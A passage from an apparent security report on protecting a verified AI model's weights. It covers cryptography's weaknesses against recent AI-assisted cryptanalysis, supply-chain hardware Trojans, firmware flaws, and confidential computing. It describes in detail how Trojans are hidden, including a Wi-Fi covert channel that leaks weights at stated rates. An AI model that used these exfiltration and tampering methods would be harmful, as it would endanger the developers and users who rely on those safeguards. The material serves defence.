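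The harder problem comes when the developer unlocks the weights, because the machine that combines the shares then holds the whole key. If that machine has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the overall risk is at least 1%, however well the five sites guard their shares. A developer that restarts its servers every day would expose the key each time. Several machines can decrypt the weights together without any of them holding the whole key, but the weights still end up unencrypted. Splitting the key is most useful for a backup that the developer rarely opens.

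### Why public-key methods could fail

A public key is mathematically related to its private key, and anyone who can work out the private key from the public one has broken the system. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the private key. In *elliptic-curve cryptography*, the owner starts from a known point on a curve, repeats a kind of addition a secret number of times and publishes the result. Recovering the secret number is called the *discrete logarithm problem*.

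Nobody has proved that the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are hard. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers trust both systems because many clever people have attacked them for decades and failed. That is decent evidence, but its strength depends on who has been trying. AES has no proof of security either, but its keys are random bits, with no public key from which an attacker could try to compute them.

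A large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. No such computer exists yet. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines its subject as algorithms designed to withstand one. NIST's two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for *digital signatures*, which show who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since.

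### What AI has done to cryptography in public

In September 2026 two engineers used AI coding agents to break the public record for factoring an RSA number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). The agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs, and the records came from better engineering and the use of idle machines, not from new mathematics. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. A 2,048-bit number, the common minimum today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit one.

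In October OpenAI's AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. This sounded much worse for encryption, because anyone can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT puzzle, a puzzle about whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis, which most experts believed, was that the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles grows like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

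This alone does not break any deployed cipher, because the puzzles are too big and the speedup is too small. If the puzzle for a 256-bit cipher has 10,000 variables and the new method takes $2^{n/\sqrt{\log_2 n}}$ steps (a simplified form of the running times in this work), solving it takes about $2^{2700}$ steps, while trying every key takes $2^{256}$. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, since factoring methods faster than exponential have existed for decades.

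Researchers have since used the refutation to attack particular problems. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that a group in Bochum posted a method for ordinary computers that finds elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in less than exponential time. This describes how the work grows with curve size and doesn't by itself give a practical attack on the curves in use. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written mostly by ChatGPT with a cryptographer prompting it, derives a similar attack on problems related to the post-quantum standards. That attack would outperform existing ones only at astronomical problem sizes.

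#### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice* problems, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These problems amount to solving a large set of linear equations whose right-hand sides each contain a small random error. School algebra would solve the equations if they had no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors included. The standards also give the equations a repeating structure to save space, and an unreleased Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure.

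Anthropic had shared its drafts two weeks earlier with independent cryptographers and the US government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If the number of structured blocks stays fixed, the attack's running time grows like $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each block. That is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, but the standards fix $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. For the smallest versions, the panel found that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few, so the attack needs much more computation than those already known.

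Cryptographers will keep working on it because a smaller constant $c$ would sharply reduce the number of operations it needs. With $n = 256$, $n^{c\log_2 n}$ equals $2^{64c}$, so $2^{1000}$ operations corresponds to a $c$ of nearly 16. A version with $c = 2$ would need $2^{128}$ operations, which is still out of reach but no longer absurd. The panel expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make the real standards easier to break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, because making a mistake while rushing to change keys is the greater risk.

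Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the other three papers increased confidence in a slower, unstructured alternative. In October, Anthropic researchers also found the source of the random-looking numbers behind the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The numbers' unknown origin had raised suspicion of a back door. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed that they came from an ordinary random-number program started with the time of day.

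AI agents have had more success breaking new cryptographic designs than solving the hard mathematical problems those designs rely on. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports breaks of eight published constructions, including an electronic voting protocol and two encryption schemes. In every case the flaw was in how the designers had used a hard problem, and the problem itself was not broken. This is a reason for a developer not to invent its own encryption for model weights.

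### The weaknesses nobody will name

On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a statement with two other federal bodies after American AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum methods.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had independently discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the cryptographic methods. The companies say the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are keeping their own methods secret.

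Neither the companies nor the agencies have named an algorithm. The best public guess, from the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, is that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His evidence is that NSA told operators to look for a list of methods that includes these curves, but accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because current rules allow none of the listed methods in US national security systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and an ordinary reminder of those rules could have contained the same list.

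*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects remarks from other people who have, or claim to have, inside knowledge, and they disagree about the urgency. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised everyone after a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the 256-bit curve P-256 was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that nobody can yet carry out. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) notes that British officials also saw no immediate threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts agreed that there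 was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to switch quickly.

By 5 December 2026, engineers had factored RSA numbers of up to 896 bits, and AI agents had broken a few little-used designs. Nobody had publicly broken AES-256, 2,048-bit RSA, the standard elliptic curves, ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Two companies had found something wrong with a method in current use, but outsiders can't tell whether it is a theoretical weakness or a working attack. A developer protecting a verified AI would be sensible to plan as though the 256-bit curves will fail and RSA may follow. If that assumption is wrong, the developer will only have made an unavoidable change a few years early.

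### Recorded today, decrypted later

Encrypted weights that leave the building today can still be exposed if someone breaks the encryption in five years. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can.

Suppose a developer sends its weights from one data centre to another in 2026, and the two ends agree on their AES key through an elliptic-curve exchange. A foreign service taps the cable and records everything. AES may remain secure for centuries, but once the service can solve the discrete logarithm in the recorded exchange, it can recover the AES key and then the weights. If there is a 10% chance each year that such an attack becomes practical (a figure invented for illustration), the chance within five years is 41%. Switching to better encryption in 2027 would not protect the 2026 recording.

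Many storage systems encrypt a disk's AES key with a public-key method and store the encrypted key beside the data. Someone who steals such a disk can read it by breaking the public-key method, without having to break AES. If the only copy of the key is in a safe elsewhere, the thief has to break AES or rob the safe. In either case, the developer should record the loss as a theft of data that the thief may later be able to read.

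A late theft matters less if AI improves quickly, since a model from 2026 may be ordinary by 2031. But a verified AI still in service then would remain a worthwhile target, because an enemy with a copy could use it to search privately for inputs that mislead the original.

The rule that an enclave runs only signed programs stops protecting it as soon as an attacker can forge signatures, although forging one for last year's software gains an attacker little. Developers have usually replaced key exchange first and left signatures for later, but Valsorda now considers replacing both urgent.

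Official timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography assumed the threat would develop more slowly. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google had set a 2029 deadline for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to move faster.

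### Relying less on public keys

Public-key cryptography became popular because strangers on the internet need to share secrets, but the few sites that hold a verified AI know each other and can send keys by courier. Ten sites need only 45 keys for every pair to have its own, and a courier can carry all of them in a pocket. With hand-carried keys and AES-256, there is no public-key exchange for anyone to record and break. A quantum computer would also help an attacker much less, since the best known quantum search still needs about $2^{128}$ steps to find a 256-bit key.

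The weak points are the courier and any key that stays in use for long. Someone who steals a key can read everything the developer ever sent using it, so both ends should replace keys often and destroy the old ones.

Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors in a row between sites. If both agree on their keys with the same elliptic curve, a single mathematical discovery could defeat them both, even if they come from different suppliers. It would be safer to give one of them hand-carried keys.

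When the developer can't avoid a public-key exchange, it can use a *hybrid*. The two ends run two different exchanges, such as an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, and mix both results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda notes that NSA, which used to recommend against hybrids, now accepts a widely available one because it wants people to move quickly. But if the 256-bit curves fail, that hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM. CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and NIST has chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Some signature methods depend only on a *hash function*, a program that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Their signatures are large, but that hardly matters when the developer signs only a few programs a month.

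A developer has to be able to replace an algorithm that fails. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, the real measure of readiness. NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could mean expensive replacements later. Replacing algorithms conflicts with RAND's design for a secure inference data centre, which gets much of its security from software and hardware that never change. The developer could resolve this by keeping the encryption in separate devices at the edge of each partition, which staff can swap without changing the rest. They have to remove the old algorithm completely, because an attacker can often trick two machines into using the weakest method they both still accept.

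### A key as large as the weights

A *one-time pad* is a form of encryption that does not rely on any calculation being hard, so no future discovery, by an AI or anyone else, would help a thief who has only the encrypted data. The pad is a string of random bits as long as the data. The sender compares each bit of data with the matching bit of the pad and writes 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. If part of a weight is 10110010 and the pad is 01101100, the encrypted version is 11011110. Repeating the step with the same pad restores the original. A thief who sees only 11011110 learns nothing, because every possible original has exactly one pad that would have produced 11011110, and all pads are equally likely.

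A one-time pad must be as long as the data it encrypts, so one terabyte of weights needs a one-terabyte key. A developer that can carry the pad safely could usually have carried the weights instead. The pad still helps in two situations. If a courier delivers it months ahead, the developer can send the encrypted weights over a cable in an emergency. The developer can also send the pad with one courier and the encrypted weights with another, so that a thief who robs only one of them gets random noise.

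The pad's size also makes it harder to steal. A 256-bit key can leak through the answers to a few questions, but a terabyte-long pad takes as long to smuggle out as the weights do.

A pad's bits must be truly random, because a pad that a program generates from a short key is only as strong as that program. The developer must also never use a pad twice. If the developer encrypts two versions of the model with the same pad, a thief can combine the encrypted files to cancel out the pad and see exactly which bits changed. A pad also doesn't prevent tampering. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted weights, so the developer has to add a secret check code that exposes any change.

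A one-time pad is worth the trouble for occasional transfers and perhaps for a backup held in two places, while AES-256 is enough for most other storage. Neither protects the weights once they reach the accelerators, because the chips, which the developer bought from someone else, have to process them unencrypted.

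## Chips and firmware altered before delivery

An accelerator passes through many companies before it reaches a data centre, and the developer can observe very few of them. Someone along the way could add a circuit that leaks the weights, or change the program that starts the server. The developer's staff would then carry the altered part past the guards and install it in the weight enclave.

### Who can alter a chip

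Most companies that design advanced chips don't make them themselves. They send a finished layout to a *foundry*, which manufactures chips for other firms. Other companies then package the chips and mount them on circuit boards.

| Step | What happens | Who could tamper, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers describe the circuit with specialised software | An engineer, or the software's supplier, adds a hidden function |
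| Integration | The design team adds ready-made blocks from other firms | A supplier hides something in a block |
| Fabrication | The foundry turns the layout into *masks*, a kind of stencil, and prints the circuit on silicon | A foundry employee, or a hacker who reaches the layout files, changes transistors or wiring |
| Testing | Staff check that each chip works | A tester lets bad chips through |
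| Packaging | A factory seals the chip in its case, and staff load its secret keys | A worker swaps the chip or copies the keys |
| Board assembly | A contractor solders the parts to a board and loads firmware | A worker adds a part or loads altered firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers and dealers store and move the machines | Someone opens a crate and swaps a board or its firmware |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates how dangerous these insiders are when they collude to plant a hardware Trojan inside a chip. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer acting together score 10 out of 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers are the most dangerous because they know which inputs almost never occur and can build a Trojan that activates only on one of them. The paper argues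 that a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to notice it. The scores only rank the threats, and more recent work has weakened the argument about manufacturers.

Rekhi and colleagues also want the testing stage secured, since a dishonest tester can let through Trojans that others inserted. Honest testers miss faults too, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass today's factory tests and later produce wrong results without any error message. Tests that miss accidental faults will probably also miss faults designed to pass them.

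### Trojans too small to see

A hardware Trojan usually has a *trigger*, which detects a rare event, and a *payload*, which then does the harm. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all. The trigger can also be time. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or block supplier that makes an accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early, so that they pass the maker's tests but later give wrong answers.

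In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues described a hardware Trojan that adds no transistors or wires to a chip. It changes only the *doping* of a few transistors, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, so that their outputs stay fixed. In a random number generator modelled on Intel's, this cut the number of possible values from $2^{128}$ to about four billion, and the generator still passed its self-test. An attacker with an ordinary computer could guess an encryption key produced by such a generator.

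In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a Trojan about as small as a single logic gate. Its capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, and loses it in normal use. If a program makes the wire switch fast enough for long enough, the capacitor fills and the program gains full control of the processor.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler method. Designers assemble most of a chip from a library of *standard cells*, which are small ready-made circuits. An inverter, for example, swaps 0 and 1, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. The researchers compared electron-microscope images of cells from four libraries with features between 90 and 28 nanometres (nm). In three, they found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of visible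 contacts. The 28 nm library had five such pairs.

Replacing two cells in the layout of a 28 nm version of Ibex, a small open-source processor, made it treat every program as fully privileged. A 65 nm version required three replacements. The new cells fitted the existing wiring, so nothing else had to change. A foundry employee with access to the layout files could do this without adding any circuitry, so the argument by Rekhi and colleagues about manufacturers now looks too optimistic.

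Dorschel and colleagues simulated the altered processor rather than manufacturing it, and they relied on existing photographs of the same cells. Their Trojan also has no trigger, so it can be noticed as soon as an ordinary program tries something forbidden and succeeds. Hiding it better would take many more cell swaps. Look-alike cells were most common at 28 nm, the smallest size studied, which is worrying because leading accelerators have much smaller features. But the study covered only one cell library per size, so it is hard to say how common look-alikes are in the newest chips.

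### Leaking a model by radio

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a Trojan could steal a whole model. The researchers imagined a small device that runs an AI model and communicates by Wi-Fi. Each Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed signal that helps the receiver tune in. The Trojan reads one byte of the weights from memory and hides it in that signal. Each of eight frequencies represents one bit, and the Trojan makes some of them 15% weaker to encode the byte. The intended receiver's error rate stays the same. An eavesdropper within range measures the eight frequencies to recover the byte.

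A full frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds, so the Trojan leaks about 3,105 bytes a second. The circuit with the Trojan needed about 1% more logic than the version without it.

| Model | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits), 8-bit weights | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit weights | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n (finds objects in pictures) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
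| Network that recognises gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large (classifies pictures) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, every stolen model was as accurate as the original after one pass. With a weak signal, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, and accuracy collapsed for every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5. The eavesdropper can correct these errors by recording several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If errors are independent and have probability $p$, a vote among three copies is wrong about $3p^2$ of the time, or 1.5 times in a million here. Nine copies were enough for all the models, though stealing MobileNetV3-Large this way takes nearly 18 hours.

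The prototype consisted of two programmable radio boards with no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They demonstrated the hidden channel, but the connection from an accelerator's memory to the radio remains a plausible assumption.

Stealing a model from a data centre this way would be much harder. Sending a terabyte at 3,105 bytes a second takes about ten years. Data-centre accelerators have no Wi-Fi transmitter, and each one normally holds only part of a large model. Besides banning wireless devices, Thiergart and colleagues require racks in weight enclaves to have shielding that weakens radio signals by a factor of ten billion. A Trojan there would have to send its data through the ordinary network, where the upload limit would apply.

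But the same channel could leak a 32-byte encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. A Trojan that alters answers or shuts the chip down doesn't need to send anything out. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack on small devices in which a model works normally on unaltered hardware and becomes harmful only on a chip with a matching Trojan. Verifying such a model on a machine without the Trojan would miss the attack, much as the verifiers tested by Szász and colleagues missed the precision switch.

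### Firmware and management controllers

Altering firmware takes no foundry and much less skill than altering a chip. The most attractive target in a server is the *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Staff use it to manage the server remotely, so it has its own network connection and keeps working when the server is off.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware for server controllers. The controller accepted requests from its own server without a password, and it identified a request's source from address lines that the sender could forge. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could therefore take full control of it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what an intruder could do next, including replacing firmware, restarting the server endlessly and permanently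 damaging it with excess voltage.

Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) independently added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. It was the first flaw in a management controller on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July 2025 for federal agencies to fix it, three weeks after the listing.

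This flaw was a programming mistake, and attackers can use it at any time in a server's life. The worry for a buyer is that before delivery, anyone who plugs into the server in a warehouse or repair shop could use such a flaw to install their own firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware on a rented cloud server could stay there and affect the next customer.

Flaws in baseboard management controllers are common. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 that the company's researchers found in AMI's firmware and nine working exploits they built. From the controller, they could write directly to the server's start-up memory and turn off Secure Boot, which lets a server start only signed programs. In 2026 runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* listed new flaws in controllers from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and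 others, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that scans had found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet.

The start-up firmware, known as UEFI, has similar problems. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) describes an October 2026 flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in firmware that most server makers use. An exploit was already in circulation, according to Harper's *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (2026). Checking signatures doesn't solve this, because some start-up programs with valid signatures from their makers let an attacker run any code before the operating system loads, according to CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026).

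Firmware is easier to defend than silicon because staff can read and replace it. When a server arrives, they can connect a programming device directly to its memory chips, compare the contents with the maker's published version, and write a fresh copy. They shouldn't read the contents through the controller, because malicious firmware can return a clean copy. However, some of the server's smaller controllers store their firmware where no outside device can read it.

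### Thompson's compiler

A developer can't rule out tampering even if it reads every line of source code for all this firmware and compiles it in-house. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

His target was the compiler that builds the finished program. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
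2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it, and restores the original source code.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but the installed compiler still contains the back door. Anyone who uses it to build a new compiler from the clean source gets another one with the same back door. Reading the source code cannot reveal the attack, because the back door exists only in the compiled program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

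The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a partial answer in the 2000s. The developer translates the clean compiler source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If no one has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should match it bit for bit. An attacker can defeat this test only by planting matching back doors in both compilers. A proof about the finished machine instructions, like the one for xv6, also avoids the problem.

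Both answers assume the processor hasn't been tampered with, and Thompson pointed out that the same trick works at lower levels. Chip design software acts as a compiler for hardware, turning a readable description into a layout with billions of transistors. A developer can compare two layout files bit for bit, but comparing a finished chip with its layout requires taking the chip apart.

### Why random inspection misses a few bad chips

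Inspectors photograph a chip under an electron microscope as they grind or etch it away. This destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 accelerators are altered and the developer inspects 1,000 at random. Each altered chip has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. The inspectors have only a 9.6% chance of finding any. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers, assuming that inspectors always recognise an altered chip.

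| Altered chips in 100,000 | Chance of finding any among 1,000 | Among 10,000 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | Almost 100% | 300 |

At an illustrative $30,000 per accelerator, 25,900 inspections would destroy $777 million worth of chips. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the 9.6% falls to 4.9%. For the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, the figure could be close to zero no matter how many chips the developer destroys.

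The number of altered chips depends on where the attacker intervened. Changing the masks used to print the chips alters every chip made with them, so inspecting a handful is enough if the change is visible. An attacker who opens crates can alter only a few machines, and random sampling will nearly always miss them. But this attacker can't rebuild the silicon and has to add a part, swap a board or change firmware. The developer can look for these changes on every machine, without damaging it, using X-rays and firmware checks.

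The hardest case is when a foundry makes one altered batch and sends it to a chosen customer. The developer can make this targeting more difficult by buying through intermediaries and picking chips at random from a large general stock. An attacker who doesn't know which chips the developer will get has to alter many, which makes discovery more likely.

Using fewer chips also lowers the risk. A developer that picks 1,000 of those 100,000 accelerators at random has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one of the ten altered ones, whereas one that uses all 100,000 is certain to. This favours a small site that only runs the finished AI.

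### What the remedies cost and miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Destroyed chips, expensive equipment and long hours of work | Changes in doping, look-alike cells, most rare alterations |
| Electrical comparison with a good chip | A chip known to be good | Small Trojans |
| Trusted foundry | Government cooperation, often older technology | Trojans in the design |
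| Split fabrication | A second factory and more failed chips | Trojans in the design |
| Unrelated chips that must agree | At least twice the hardware | Leaks |
| Open designs | Little choice of products | Anything the factory changes |

A chip's lowest layers, which contain the transistors, are the most expensive to photograph. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal wiring layer. Some microscope methods can reveal doping, but using them across a whole chip is slow and costly.

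Dorschel and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy for look-alike cells. Anyone can identify the matching pairs in advance, so designers can avoid using them, with very little increase in chip area or loss of speed. This works only if the customer asks for it before the chip maker finishes the design.

**Electrical tests.** A tester can compare a chip's power use or timing with those of a good chip without damaging either. *Two Countermeasures* puts the detection limit at Trojans between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 the size of the whole design. Even at the lower limit, a Trojan of just under 10 million transistors can escape detection on a chip with 100 billion. The Trojan in Ibex was far smaller, needing only two swapped cells. Designers can also build detection circuits into the chip, but a malicious foundry can alter those too.

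**Trusted and split fabrication.** The US government's Trusted Foundry programme accredits factories for sensitive chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only for work on a government contract, and that accredited factories have mostly made older kinds of chip than leading accelerators. In split fabrication, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the upper wiring. The advanced foundry then doesn't know exactly what each transistor is for, so it can't easily tell which two cells to swap. But it can guess some of the connections from the layout, and aligning the work of two factories is difficult.

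**Unrelated suppliers.** A developer can run the same calculation on chips from two makers and stop if the answers differ. Suppose each maker independently has a 5% chance of having a Trojan in its chips. A false answer gets through only if both are compromised and give the same false answer, which has a chance of at most $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. But both chips hold the weights, and a thief needs only one of them, so the chance that a Trojan could leak the weights rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Adding suppliers therefore makes undetected false answers less likely but theft of the weights more likely, unless the parts are connected in series, like the two encryptors between SL5 sites, so that a thief has to get past both.

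Chips from different makers also round differently, so their answers won't always match exactly, and the developer would need a tolerance like the one in the replay checks. Different brands may share a hidden supplier. AMI's controller firmware runs in servers from Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Supermicro and others, according to Eclypsium, so servers from two of these brands may have the same flaw.

**Open designs.** Published designs let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions, and give buyers a reference to compare a chip against. But Dorschel and colleagues still hid a Trojan in the layout of Ibex, an open-source design. Serious flaws can also remain in open code for a long time. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC, the main open-source firmware for management controllers, including a login bypass.

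Under the SL5 Standard, a developer keeps a list of suppliers ranked by how much depends on them, and its contracts hold subcontractors to the same security rules. The developer vets outside engineers who work on critical parts. It inspects hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If no supplier of a critical part is acceptable, it has the part custom-made.

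Thiergart and colleagues also require tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance. Staff check that the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator proves its identity correctly, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These tests help find missing or broken features, but a dormant Trojan would pass them all. The contracts may also be hard to get, since buyers have too little bargaining power to demand access to a foundry's staff or files.

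### Designing for some bad chips

No combination of these remedies can assure a developer that 100,000 highly complex accelerators are all free of tampering. It is more realistic to assume that some are compromised and to surround them with a few much simpler, more trustworthy devices.

The devices that matter most are the upload limiter, the data diodes, the module that holds the keys and the machine that compares answers. The first three can use small, slow chips made with older technology, which have larger features that are easier to photograph and no look-alike cells. The developer needs very few of these devices, so it can destroy most of what it buys. Suppose it orders 100 upload limiters, has inspectors take 80 apart and installs the other 20. If someone altered two of the 100, the chance that the inspectors miss both is $\frac{20}{100} \times \frac{19}{99}$, or 3.8%. If someone altered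 only one, the chance of missing it is 20%, which is a good reason to connect two limiters in series, each from a different maker.

This defense works best against compromised accelerators that try to steal the weights, because a Trojan that can read the weights still has to send them through the limiter. It helps against theft of keys only if the keys never enter an accelerator, but Thiergart and colleagues want every accelerator to hold some keys of its own. Those keys should be useless outside the building.

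Chips altered to corrupt the AI's answers are hard to detect. The developer can repeat a random sample of the AI's work on another maker's chips and compare the results, and can do this for all the work behind the most important decisions. A hardware Trojan that corrupts one answer in a million would usually escape a 1% sample, but repeating everything doubles the cost of running the AI.

Containment does not protect against a Trojan that switches the accelerators off. If one foundry made them all, a single trigger could disable every one on the same day. The developer would then need spares from a different foundry, and would need to have tested the AI on them in advance because their arithmetic may differ. Few developers will want to pay for a second set of accelerators that sits idle. A smaller reserve, enough to keep the AI's most important work going, would cost less and would also help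 if someone sabotaged chips that were sound on delivery.

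## Protecting the model while it runs

While the model runs, its weights are unencrypted in the accelerators' memory. On an ordinary server, an intruder who takes over the operating system can read them. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running the model in a part of the machine that the operating system can't read.

Chip makers developed confidential computing for cloud customers who don't trust the company whose machines they rent. The developer of a verified AI would probably own its machines, but an intruder or administrator with full control of a server has the same powers over it as a dishonest cloud company would. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the ways to improve AI security that it considers.

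### From power-on to the first answer

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its accelerators protect a model while it runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest for the H100 by recording the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the small processors inside the chip.

To protect a model, an H100 needs a main processor from Intel or AMD that can run a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts and makes inaccessible to all other software on the server.

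| Step | What happens | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Root of trust | The accelerator holds a secret key that NVIDIA burned into the silicon | NVIDIA and its factories, to have kept no copy |
| 2. Measured start-up | Small processors in the accelerator start in turn. The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on their firmware and records a fingerprint of it | NVIDIA's programmers, and whoever guards its signing keys |
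| 3. Attestation | The accelerator and the main processor each sign a report of what they are running, and a verifier program compares the reports with approved values | NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, and whoever runs the verifier |
| 4. Release of the key | If both reports pass, a key server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights | The staff who set the key server's rules |
| 5. Decryption | The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with a temporary key that it shares with the accelerator, which decrypts them inside the chip | Intel or AMD, and the authors of the software in the virtual machine |
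| 6. Running | The main processor encrypts its own memory and its traffic with the accelerator. A firewall closes the accelerator's memory to the rest of the server | All of the chip makers, and everyone who can touch the machine |

During attestation, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the accelerator back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. It then compares the fingerprints in the accelerator's report with values NVIDIA publishes. A pass shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware, though that firmware may still have flaws. A pass also can't rule out a later break-in, because attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Thiergart and colleagues want attestation repeated continuously, with a log that shows any tampering.

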